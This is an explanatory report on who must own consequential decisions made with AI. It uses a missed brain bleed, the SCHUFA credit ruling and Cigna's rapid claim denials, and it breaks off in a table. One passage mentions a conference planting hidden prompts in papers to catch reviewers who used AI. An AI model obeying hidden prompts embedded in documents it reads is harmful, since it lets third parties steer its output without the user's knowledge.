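# Who must own an AI output when it decides something that matters

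## What does it mean to own a decision made with AI?

The owner of a decision made with artificial intelligence (AI) is the identifiable person or organisation that must explain the decision, can change it and bears its consequences. Identifying the owner matters most for consequential decisions (those that seriously affect someone's health, liberty, money, work or legal position), such as decisions about a diagnosis, an insurance claim, a loan or a court filing. The AI system cannot be the owner. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and that most philosophers deny it moral agency. The owner must therefore be a person or an institution, and usually several of them contributed to the decision.

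### The missed bleed

A patient might come to an emergency department at night after a fall. Staff scan the patient's head by computed tomography (CT), and software checks the scan for bleeding and reports none. The radiologist on duty looks at the images, agrees and signs a report, and the patient goes home. But the patient does have a bleed, a layer of blood a few millimetres thick under the brain's outer membrane, and it grows before anyone finds it.

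The case is invented but plausible. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) reports on a commercial detection tool that ran alongside the normal readings at Geneva University Hospitals for three months. Of 2,153 emergency head CTs, 331 showed bleeding. The tool missed 53 of these and the residents (radiologists in training) missed 12. Both missed the same six, including two thin bleeds like the one in the example. The number missed by both may be a little higher, because the senior radiologist's report served as the reference and the count would leave out any bleed that everyone overlooked.

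Four parties contributed to what happened to the patient. The developer trained the software, set the threshold at which it flags a scan, and stated its intended use. The developer could know how the tool performed on its own test scans, but not much about this hospital's patients. It may also have warned against using the tool the way the hospital did. Annalise Enterprise, for example, flags suspected findings on brain CTs. The intended use in its clearance document from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, excludes ruling out a finding and making clinical decisions based on the results alone.

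The hospital bought the tool and chose to show its negative results to radiologists. It could have found out what the tool misses, and a hospital that doesn't know this usually hasn't checked. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on the same 3,902 head CTs from a Stockholm hospital, 176 of which showed bleeding. The products found 61.4%, 63.6% and 90.3% of the bleeds. Even a reader who accepted every correct flag from the best product would still have missed seven. A good score at one hospital also doesn't guarantee a good score at another. Pedrini and colleagues compared six studies of the product used in Geneva, and the share of bleeds it found ranged from 68.2% to 92.3%. A health service can also count misses after it starts using a tool. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists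 in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) reports that three tools missed 15 of 580 bleeds, 11 of 238 and 19 of 283 over more than 15 months of routine work.

The head of radiology wrote the local rules on who reads the scan, whether a second radiologist checks it before the patient leaves, and what staff may do after a "no bleed" result. Anyone in that post could learn from published work where such tools are weak. In Geneva, the software found 97.7% of cases with several types of bleeding, but only 58.5% of those with subdural bleeding alone, the type in the example.

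The radiologist had the images and decided what went in the report, but she could not see why the software found nothing. She knew that it had trouble detecting thin subdural bleeds only if somebody had told her.

### Four things called responsibility

Who is responsible for the missed bleed depends on what "responsible" means. Porter and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York, build on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four senses. In this report's terms, these are causing an outcome, holding a duty, having to give reasons, and being liable.

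Causing an outcome is the least demanding of them. The York group count an actor as a cause if the actor's conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. For the missed bleed, the set might be this: the tool overlooks thin bleeds, the hospital displays its negative results, nobody does a second reading before discharge, and the radiologist relies on the output. Without any one of these, the rest would not suffice, so the developer, the hospital, the head of radiology, the radiologist and the software are all causes. But if the radiologist had made up her mind before she looked at the output, her own error and the absent second reading would have been enough, and the software would not have been a cause. In Geneva, the tool missed the same six bleeds as the residents, but it caused none of their misses because they never saw its results.

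Holding a duty is different because a duty attaches to a role before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues at York include a role's tasks, moral duties and legal duties in this sense of responsibility, and they allow software only the tasks. The tool failed at its task of flagging bleeds, but it owed the patient nothing. The radiologist owed the patient a careful reading, and the hospital owed a reasonably safe service. Porter and colleagues also give four tests of whether a duty is well assigned: it should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the holder's abilities and support, and not conflict with the holder's other duties. For example, a department that cut its night staff because the software saves time might still require the night radiologist to read every scan as if the software did not exist. That rule is clear, but it is probably not achievable with the support available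 and probably conflicts with the radiologist's other duties.

*Answerability* is the duty and the ability to explain a decision to those entitled to ask. The York framework places it under moral responsibility and requires that the actor was a cause, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and was in a position to foresee the consequences. Blame also requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. A person can therefore owe an explanation without deserving blame, which seems right for the radiologist if nobody told her what the tool tends to miss. She can explain why she saw no bleed, but only the hospital and the head of radiology can explain why the hospital put a "no bleed" message on her screen when the developer had advised against using the tool to rule anything out.

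*Liability* is legal exposure to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the patient would usually claim negligence, and must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. An employer is often liable for an employee's negligence, so the hospital may have to pay for the radiologist's mistake even if its own conduct was sound. The developer might face a claim for a defective product, though it would presumably rely first on its warning about intended use.

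A worked case from the York group shows that the party held liable for a decision can differ from the one who ought to explain it. A crewless cargo ship loses contact with its remote operator on shore. Its AI collision-avoidance system takes over but cannot classify an approaching vessel because salt has covered the cameras, and the two ships collide, killing several sailors. The operator had a duty to steer clear but could not do so without the connection, and so does not have to justify the failure to steer, but might have to justify a failure to raise the alarm. The ship's owner could have foreseen that dirty cameras would make a collision more likely, and so owes some explanation. In the scenario, the successful lawsuit is against the manufacturer. Porter and colleagues remark that a claimant may prefer to sue over the cameras, since tracing the AI system's failure back to a person or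 company could be extremely complicated. Claimants sue over what they can prove, which is one reason why liability is a poor guide to who ought to explain a decision.

### The slide and the gap

The worry that computers would make decisions for which nobody answers predates today's AI systems. A slide from an internal IBM training course, reportedly from 1979, begins "A computer can never be held accountable." Its second sentence concludes that computers should therefore not make management decisions. The slide's origin is poorly documented. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) reports that a Twitter user seems to have been the first to share it online, in 2017, that a flood later destroyed the original, and that IBM's archivists could not find a copy. That user is the only source for the date.

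The slide's first sentence still describes the law. Its second sentence is advice that banks, employers and public agencies have since ignored on a large scale, as the philosopher Trystan Goetze observes in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. The advice follows from the first sentence only if nobody else can answer for what the computer decides.

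Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can own the decisions of some machines. Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not, because the manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the manual. This arrangement fails for a machine that learns, because its behaviour comes from training and experience that the manufacturer cannot fully inspect and the operator cannot predict. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a growing class of machine actions, since nobody had enough control over them. He called this the responsibility gap.

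One of Matthias's examples, software that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, is close to the head CT case. He considered having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but dismissed this as a "trivial solution" because the developers meant the system for places that have no expert. An emergency department does have one, but this only partly closes the responsibility gap if the expert cannot tell when to distrust the output. The hospital can know how often its tool misses a bleed, but it cannot predict which one the tool will miss next. Matthias thought knowing the rate did not help, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible for one.

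That seems too strict. A hospital that knows its tool misses one bleed in ten, and uses it anyway, has made a decision of its own, with reasons it can state and a patient can challenge. Matthias partly allows for this when he grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky machine without proper warning, but he sets the matter aside as a different point. It is close to the main point for ownership, because people still control the choice to rely on a tool even when they don't control an individual output. His argument does establish that control over the output alone will often be too weak to support responsibility. Goetze adds that someone would still need to answer for a more accurate system, since even the most accurate system may err, and a technically correct output may still do harm.

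### Anchors and owners

Some recent writers call the place where responsibility finally lies an *anchor*. The term is new, and they disagree about what it means.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, use "responsibility anchor" for a person or an established organisational role with formal authority "to accept or reject residual risk", the risk that remains after all the checks. They are writing about software teams, where AI agents now write and test code faster than people can decide whether to release it. An agent may do any amount of the work, but it cannot accept the risk. Technical access does not make someone an anchor either. An administrator may be able to merge new code into a product without any authority to accept the business or safety risk, while a compliance officer may have that authority but no access to the system. To find the anchors, Wang and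 Liu propose comparing the written rules, the technical permissions and what people actually do. If the three conflict, they hold that no one can validly accept the risk until someone resolves the conflict. A change can also need several anchors. In their example, a new status for unpaid orders affects both the order system and the payment system, and if different people govern the two, both must accept it.

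Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, instead uses the term "accountability anchoring" for a property of a task. A task has this property when a particular human must personally answer for the result, whether under the law, under professional rules or as someone entrusted with another's interests. That human must be "the accountable principal", not just a supervisor of the work. Even an easy task can have this property. Signing a simple tax return takes no skill that software lacks, but a person must still sign it under penalty of perjury.

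Wang and Liu's definition identifies who has the authority to approve a decision, while Li's identifies which tasks need a named owner. Li requires that owner to be a particular person, but Wang and Liu accept an institutional role. Both definitions leave something out when applied to the head CT. Wang and Liu's test would probably lead to whoever in the hospital could accept the tool's known misses, but their anchor need not explain anything to the patient. Li classes sorting radiology images as work that AI does natively, with no accountability requirement, and reserves that requirement for tasks such as treatment planning. That distinction may hold in ordinary cases, but in this example sorting the image was very nearly the same act as deciding to send the patient home.

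From here on, *owner* means an identifiable person or organisation that must explain the decision, can change it, and bears its consequences. Wang and Liu require something close to the second condition and Li something close to the third, but neither requires all three. The duty to explain, or answerability, is owed to the people the decision affects. Different decisions in the same case can have different owners, so the owner of the signed report need not own the choice to use the software. In the head CT case, the three conditions are split between different parties. The radiologist could have changed the report, the hospital will probably pay, and people who never saw the scan would have to explain why a "no bleed" message was on the screen at all.

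## When does an AI output become decisive?

An AI output is decisive when it settles a consequential decision in practice, regardless of who formally signs off. An insurer might state in its manual that software only recommends and a trained reviewer decides every claim. The manual wouldn't show whether reviewers studied each file or accepted each recommendation without studying the file. Only reviewers who study the files can give reasons for a denial beyond repeating the recommendation.

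Likewise, the "no bleed" message on the head CT was advisory if the radiologist would have signed the same report whatever it said, and decisive if a "possible bleed" message would have made her look again and find the blood. Nobody can tell which from her signature, so lawmakers have had to find wording that doesn't treat a signature as proof that the output was only advisory.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

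The best-known wording is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person can then give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

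The word "solely" seems to let a company say that its software decides nothing if it puts an employee at the end of the process or sells its scores to someone else who makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made the second option much harder in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and wanted some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

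The CJEU did not accept this. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that where a score plays such "a determining role", calculating it is already a decision under Article 22. Part of its reasoning was that the applicant would otherwise be entitled to an explanation that nobody was both obliged and able to give. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to disclose the logic behind the score, and the bank would have to but generally could not, because it doesn't have the information.

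The ruling depends heavily on the facts of the case. A Verfassungsblog commentary (2023), from a site on constitutional law, notes that whether a score could be a decision was less clear than whether the other conditions were met, and that the court settled the point by relying on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Nobody measured how often banks depart from a score. An agency whose customers use its scores more loosely could therefore argue that the ruling does not cover it. The finding about refusals also applies only to low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score but still examine high-scoring applicants carefully, in which case the score decides the refusals but not the approvals.

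Article 22 still applies as written, though a change is under discussion. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the change seemed to have disappeared from a draft by the Council, which represents the member states. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The EU's separate AI Act will add duties for AI systems used in hiring and credit scoring, but lawmakers have postponed these until 2 December 2027 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital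 Omnibus*, 2026).

### The British and Colorado tests

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behaviour. For most decisions, the test now determines which safeguards a person gets rather than whether the organisation may automate. Unless a solely automated decision uses sensitive data such as health records, the organisation no longer needs one of the narrow exceptions, but it must still tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention.

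The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, although ministers can make regulations that say what counts. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already described the idea in its guidance on AI. Under that guidance, reviewers must not apply a recommendation as a matter of routine, must have the authority and competence to go against it, and must weigh it with other information about the case. These requirements are sensible, but much of the guidance concerns what reviewers are able to do. An employer can document authority and competence with job descriptions and training records, and a reviewer who has both may still never disagree with the software.

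Colorado's 2024 AI law set a much lower bar. It covered systems that make a consequential decision, or are a "substantial factor" in making one, in areas such as lending, employment, insurance and health care. An output was a substantial factor if it helped to make the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. A score that a loan officer weighs alongside ten other factors would probably qualify, because it could tip a close case. This definition is too broad as a test of who settled the decision, because it doesn't distinguish a score that tips one application in fifty from a score that determines all of them, though it may suit a law that mainly requires companies to document and disclose their systems. Colorado's legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they passed a narrower replacement, due to apply from January 2027, under which the test is whether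 an output "materially influences" the decision.

The three tests can give different answers for the same office. Suppose claims reviewers have full authority and the training to overrule the software, but do so only once a year. The 2024 Colorado wording would easily cover the software. Under the British test, the regulator might find meaningful human involvement if it looked mainly at the reviewers' powers, but not if it looked at how they used them. The reasoning in SCHUFA would suggest that the software makes the decision, because the outcome almost always follows its output.

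### What it costs to disagree

People who work with these systems notice what happens to them when they disagree with an output, which the statutes leave out. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who had each used a workplace AI system for at least three months. It sorts the systems into three roles. An *assistant* suggests or flags something, and the worker decides. An *arbiter* decides, and the worker explains the result to the customer. A *manager* directs the work, or makes recommendations that become the expected course of action.

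The researchers distinguished AI acting as a manager from AI acting as an assistant by whether people had to justify departing from its output. The doctors in the study checked and overrode the output as a normal part of their job. A recruiting director said that every discussion started from the system's recommendation, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". The software he described only made recommendations, so an organisation chart would probably have shown it as an assistant.

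A reviewer who agrees with an AI output can close the file with a click, while one who disagrees has to write a paragraph and perhaps persuade a supervisor. When a reviewer has a hundred files to finish by the evening, that extra work would discourage disagreement even if no rule did. This adds to the effect of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence.

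However, a required justification does not prove that an output is decisive. A crew member at a multinational chain told Lee and colleagues that when someone came in to check whether staff were following the scheduling system, the staff would follow it for a while and then go back to doing what they preferred. The system was the official default and ignoring it brought complaints, but it often did not determine who did what.

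The test also does not apply to an arbiter, because the worker cannot depart from its output. The bankers in the study used automated underwriting systems, which approved or refused loans. Two of them described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a medical insurance problem, and the system gave the bankers few ways to record this or change the result. They still had to face the customer. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," another banker said. The researchers call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which the worker remains accountable for an outcome even though the system has taken some or all of the authority over it. Such a banker cannot own the refusal, because she cannot change it or give the real reasons for it.

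The study is small, and the workers in each role came mainly from one industry, so it cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the industry. It also relied on workers' accounts of their own decisions. One of the radiologists said that humans "make the final call". He may well be right, but people are not necessarily good judges of how much a suggestion has swayed them, so its influence has to be measured.

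### Measuring decisiveness

The simplest measurement compares what reviewers do after each kind of output. Suppose reviewers at an insurer deny 98 of every 100 claims the software marks "deny" and 3 of every 100 it marks "approve". The difference is 95 percentage points. It would be 100 if reviewers always followed the software and 0 if their decisions were unrelated to its output.

Both figures are necessary. A reviewer who denied 98% of all claims, whatever their marks, would agree with 98% of the "deny" marks, but would also deny 98% of the claims marked "approve". The difference would be zero, which correctly shows that the marks don't influence this reviewer.

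Even a difference of 95 points does little by itself to prove that the reviewers are rubber-stamping the software's marks, because the software and the reviewers may both be responding to the merits of each claim. If the policy clearly excludes a treatment, good software will mark the claim "deny" and a careful reviewer will independently deny it. Reviewers who had never seen the marks might have denied 96 of the first hundred claims and 4 of the second, a difference of 92 points.

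An insurer could check whether a reviewer is judging claims carefully or just following the software by hiding the output for a random sample of claims and comparing the results. The test is worth running, but it is weak when the software is usually right. If the software errs on 2 claims in 100, both kinds of reviewer would reach the same result on the other 98, so the insurer could tell them apart only on those two.

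Outputs known to be wrong are much better evidence. The insurer could take 200 similar claims that experts agree it should pay, mark half of them "deny", leave the rest unmarked, and put them all into the normal queue. The unmarked claims show how often reviewers deny a good claim without a recommendation from the software. The table gives invented results for two reviewers whose ordinary records are identical.

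| Claims denied, out of 100 | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims marked "deny" | 98 | 98 |
| Ordinary claims marked "approve" | 3 | 3 |
| Payable claims with no mark | 4 | 4 |
| Payable claims wrongly marked "deny" | 6 | 90 |

The false mark adds 2 denials for Reviewer A and 86 for Reviewer B. This increase measures decisiveness, which is how much more often the outcome changes when the output changes and the case stays the same. Reviewer A agrees with the software because it is usually right, while Reviewer B would have signed almost anything. An auditor who looked only at the first two rows could not tell them apart.

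The insurer should also run the test with claims that it ought to refuse but that are marked "approve", because an output can be decisive in only one direction, as the SCHUFA finding about low scores suggests. Some of the false marks should be subtle, since even someone skimming the file may notice an absurd one. Reviewers can know that tests take place, but not which claims are tests, and staff must intercept the results before they reach a claimant. Airports already test screeners in a similar way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. A hospital could use archived scans for which it already knows the diagnosis.

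Reliance on an AI output has to be measured separately for each type of case, because an average over all cases can mislead. A radiologist might ignore the software on large, obvious bleeds but depend on it for thin ones. Overall reliance could then be low even though it is high for the patients at risk.

None of the legal tests sets a threshold above which an output counts as decisive, so any threshold is a judgement. It is reasonable to call an output decisive if changing it would change the result in more than half of cases of a given type, because the output, rather than the reviewer, then usually settles those cases. A more cautious organisation might choose a lower threshold where errors are hard to reverse, such as in decisions to discharge patients from hospital.

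The test also cannot detect influence that comes before the review. If the software pays most claims automatically and sends only the doubtful ones to a person, it decides the automatic payments itself, and there is no reviewer to test. The software may also determine what the reviewer is judging. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that an AI system's authority often begins before any final decision, when need becomes a predicted cost or merit becomes a score. A caseworker who receives only the predicted cost may often overrule the recommendation and still never ask how much help the person needs.

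### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Outsiders can rarely insert false outputs into a company's work, but they can sometimes find out how long the reviews took and so estimate the most judgement that could have gone into them.

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), published by ProPublica, describes how the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to deny claims. The system compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna would not pay for. A company doctor then signed the denials, because many states require a physician to make such denials. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing 50 at a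 time took about ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, enough to occupy about 70 doctors full time for the two months. Five minutes is an assumption, but even 30 seconds per claim would take 2,500 hours, 25 times as long as at 1.2 seconds.

The average doesn't rule out a few careful reviews among many quick ones, but the total time limits how many there could have been. If the doctors had spent all 100 hours on five-minute reviews, they could have reviewed only 1,200 claims, or 0.4%. For nearly all of the rest, a doctor would hardly have had time to open the file, let alone find a reason to disagree.

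Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that matched codes without AI and was meant to pay doctors faster for routine procedures. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care because of them. That timing limits the harm, although a patient may still face an unexpected bill. Whether PxDx counts as AI matters less, because a fixed list of codes can settle a claim as completely as a trained model can.

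Cigna's best defence is probably that many of these claims needed no medical judgement. If the policy plainly does not cover a test for a certain diagnosis, matching the codes is enough. This may describe a large share of the 300,000 claims. But in that case the real decision was which codes to match, and the people who made it are the ones who can explain it and change it. The doctor's signature suggested a medical review that, on this account, was unnecessary.

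The published figures count the denials but not the flagged claims that doctors chose to pay, so nobody outside Cigna can use them to calculate how often a flag led to a denial. The evidence that the flags were decisive is the review time, which was so short that almost nothing else could have decided the outcome.

In July 2023, patients filed a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in a federal court in California. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others go ahead. The judge was deciding whether the patients' allegations, if true, could support a legal claim, so the ruling did not settle whether a doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds has reviewed it.

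## What makes a person or organisation a valid owner?

The Cigna doctors who signed denials 50 at a time had medical training, the legal power to deny a claim and a licence they could lose, but they did not have, or did not take, time to read the file. Owning a decision takes more than signing it. To explain a decision, a person needs competence, evidence and time. To change it, they need the authority to decide and the practical power to refuse what the software proposes. To bear the consequences, they need something to lose, and there must be a body that can impose the loss. None of this helps the person affected unless they can find out who the owner is.

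### Seven conditions

The easiest way to see that an owner needs all seven is to take them away one at a time.

A valid owner must be *identifiable*. Suppose three hospitals share a night service for reading scans. Reports go out under the service's name, but the service is only an arrangement between the hospitals, and nobody records which hospital's radiologist read each scan. A radiologist who missed a bleed may have been well qualified, unhurried and free to disagree with the software, but the patient still has nobody to ask, because each hospital can say the radiologist probably worked for one of the others.

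A radiologist whose contract ended yesterday may still have a working login. She could study a scan for as long as she liked and correct the report, and her professional regulator could punish her for a mistake. But even if her correction is accurate, she has no *authority*, because the hospital no longer allows her to decide anything about its patients.

A person can have formal authority over a decision but lack the *competence* to make it well. A hospital's night rules might give a doctor in her first week of radiology full authority over head scans. She has the images, a quiet shift and the right to overrule the software, but she has never learned what a thin subdural bleed looks like. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, leave competence off their list of conditions because, they reason, a competent person is roughly one who knows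 what to do and is able to do it, which their other conditions already cover. Competence still seems worth listing separately for an owner, because a lack of it needs a different remedy. Training would help the new doctor in a way that more information about the software would not.

The bank in the SCHUFA case lacked only *evidence*. It could have made the loan, and its staff understood lending, but it could not explain a refusal without the logic behind the score. Evidence also has to come from outside the output. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bibliography: an entry with authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so a checker who reads only the citing paper cannot tell. Likewise, a lawyer can reread an AI-drafted court filing three times and not know whether the cases it cites exist until she looks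 them up.

The Cigna reviews lacked *time*. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as weakening other conditions. A person with a few seconds to react to a warning cannot learn enough about it, and an override button that works for only a split second gives almost no power. Li and colleagues list time itself, alongside evidence and powers to act, among the things that whoever signs off must have. Listing time separately is practical because an organisation sets its reviewers' workload and can measure it. Reviewers must also be able to use the time they have. Sterz and colleagues describe a job monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles that is so dull a normal person's mind wanders. They would say that this person lacks self-control, although the job is at fault.

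Someone can have authority on paper without the *power to refuse*. A claims reviewer's manual might let her overrule the software, but if nobody reads her overrides, the denial letters go out anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options", like a stop button that doesn't work, and distinguish them from real options that are merely unattractive, like halting a production line for no reason. A reviewer who loses part of her bonus with every override falls somewhere between the two. A fair test might be whether the penalty would stop most conscientious people. Lacking a real choice also seems to change how people see their part in an outcome. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash.

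The last condition is that the owner has *something to lose* and that a body such as a court or regulator can impose the loss. A hospital might send its night scans to a company abroad that has no insurance, no assets and no licence in the hospital's country. The company's radiologist may read every scan carefully, but if she misses a bleed, the company can ignore the patient's complaints, and no court or regulator within the patient's reach can act against it.

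### Understanding and control

Most of the conditions about knowledge and power have a precedent in the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, asked how people could stay in control of a weapon that selects its own targets. They thought keeping a human "in the loop" was not enough, since someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. They began with a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory from a single mind to people and machines acting together, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

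*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the relevant facts of the situation. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It classified similar new pictures well, but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A bleed detector could fail in a similar way if, instead of blood, it learned to recognise the scanner in the trauma unit, where most of the bleeds turn up. Tracking is a property of the system, so it cannot identify an owner by itself. But it adds to the evidence an owner needs, because a hospital that knows only how often a tool is right may not know what the tool is responding to.

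*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold these effects against them. The same person must meet both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will make the moral decisions, and commanders who know the decisions are theirs but overestimate the weapon. Between them they have all the necessary knowledge, but nobody meets the tracing condition, so there is a responsibility gap. The missed bleed could easily have the same structure, with the developer knowing that its software was weak on thin bleeds but leaving the decisions to doctors, and the radiologist knowing that she would answer for the report but trusting the software too much.

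An owner does not have to meet every condition when the output appears. Responsibility theorists often use the example of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely at the time of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the idea to pilots, who normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot should check beforehand, personally or through others, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and did not, he can be responsible for a collision he could no longer prevent. If nobody in his position could have discovered the fault, responsibility may shift to the designers, who have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult. Similarly, a head of radiology can own a rule about relying on the software even if she is asleep when the rule is applied,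 as long as she could examine the software when she wrote the rule.

This account overlaps with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. To reduce the risks of an AI system, they argue, a person needs causal power (being able to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. In their view, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, and adding fitting intentions makes the oversight effective. Their example of someone who lacks fitting intentions is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. His oversight is ineffective because he creates the harm he is supposed to prevent. But he surely owns those decisions, since he understood them and could have decided otherwise, and he is the person the rejected applicants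 should be able to pursue. Good intentions are therefore a reason to choose someone as an owner, but not a condition for being one.

In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) uses the term *unowned judgment* for an AI-shaped evaluation, claim or decision that enters consequential work without anyone who can answer for it. His main case is the review of scientific papers. One reviewer forms her own view and uses AI to polish the wording. Another submits objections that a model generated and that he could not defend if the paper's author replied. A rule against using AI prohibits both. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts in 2026 to catch reviewers who had broken such a rule, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye points out that detecting AI use reveals little about what the reviewer delegated or could defend.

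Ye would have institutions set up ownership checkpoints instead, listing the judgments for which a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to a challenge, and take responsibility for correcting the judgment and for what follows from it. In peer review, these might include the assessment of a paper's novelty and the final recommendation. The judgment may come from a model, so long as the reviewer has assessed it independently and agrees with it. This seems right for a radiologist too. She can own a finding that the software noticed first if she has assessed it herself, but merely copying a finding from the screen doesn't make it hers.

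### Must an owner have something to lose?

Ye's test asks for understanding, endorsement and repair, but it does not require that anyone can punish the owner. *The Responsibility Anchor* (Mingdong He, 2026) makes that the central requirement. In this third use of the word, a responsibility anchor is a position where a sanction can be applied and count as the subject's own loss. Under the article's carrier principle, responsibility is real only where there is something to take away. Otherwise it is "nominal", or only a declaration.

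Mingdong He sets four requirements. *Identity* means the entity punished is the one that acted, and remains so over time. A firm that denies claims for a year and then transfers its business to a new company would presumably fail this test. *Stake* means the entity has something to lose. *Enforceability* seems to rule out the reading company abroad, which no court can reach, and *non-avoidability* seems to rule out an insurer that can dissolve itself before the judgment.

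The definition of stake is the most original part. A subject has a stake if its ability to act depends on whatever the sanction works through, even if the sanction does not hurt. A radiologist cannot practise without her licence, so she has a stake if a regulator can suspend it, whether or not she is ashamed of her mistake. By the same reasoning, a hospital can have a stake without having feelings. Mingdong He uses this reasoning to propose a way of sanctioning AI systems through a registry and an account.

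There are two practical objections to making sanctions central. Ye reports an interview study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists widely used generative AI for drafting and translation but were reluctant to tell colleagues, who might have thought them lazy. When people lose credit for disclosing AI use, they hide it, and then nobody can examine which judgments they delegated. Ye therefore wants channels for disclosing AI use without immediate sanction, and puts correcting errors ahead of assigning blame. Sterz and colleagues raise the other objection. They argue that accountability, meaning an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct, usually helps oversight but can also damage it, for example by discouraging reviewers from making overrides they have to report.

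Both objections are sound, but they apply to what an organisation punishes, and a sanction must still be possible. An insurer could avoid discouraging overrides by asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the software. It could also punish a reviewer for hiding her use of AI or refusing to correct an error, but never for admitting that she used AI or made an error.

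Some exposure to loss should be required because the patient otherwise depends on goodwill. A doctor whom no court, employer or regulator could sanction might still explain a missed bleed honestly and put it right. If she chose not to, she would face no sanction, and the patient would have no one to complain to. For a minor decision, the loss might be no more than an employer's reprimand. But exposure is not sufficient by itself. Mingdong He observes that a sanction with nobody to attribute the act to "produces a fund". A compensation fund for injured patients has plenty to lose and can pay promptly, but it made no decision, so it has nothing to explain or change.

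### The candidates in the head CT case

The missed bleed involved several decisions, and a party can be a good owner of one and a poor owner of another. The table shows whether each candidate is a valid owner of the decision it could most plausibly own. It assumes the hospital also has an ethics committee, which advised on buying the tool. The entries are based on the invented case and on how such bodies usually work.

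| | Radiologist | Head of radiology | Hospital | Developer | Ethics committee | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
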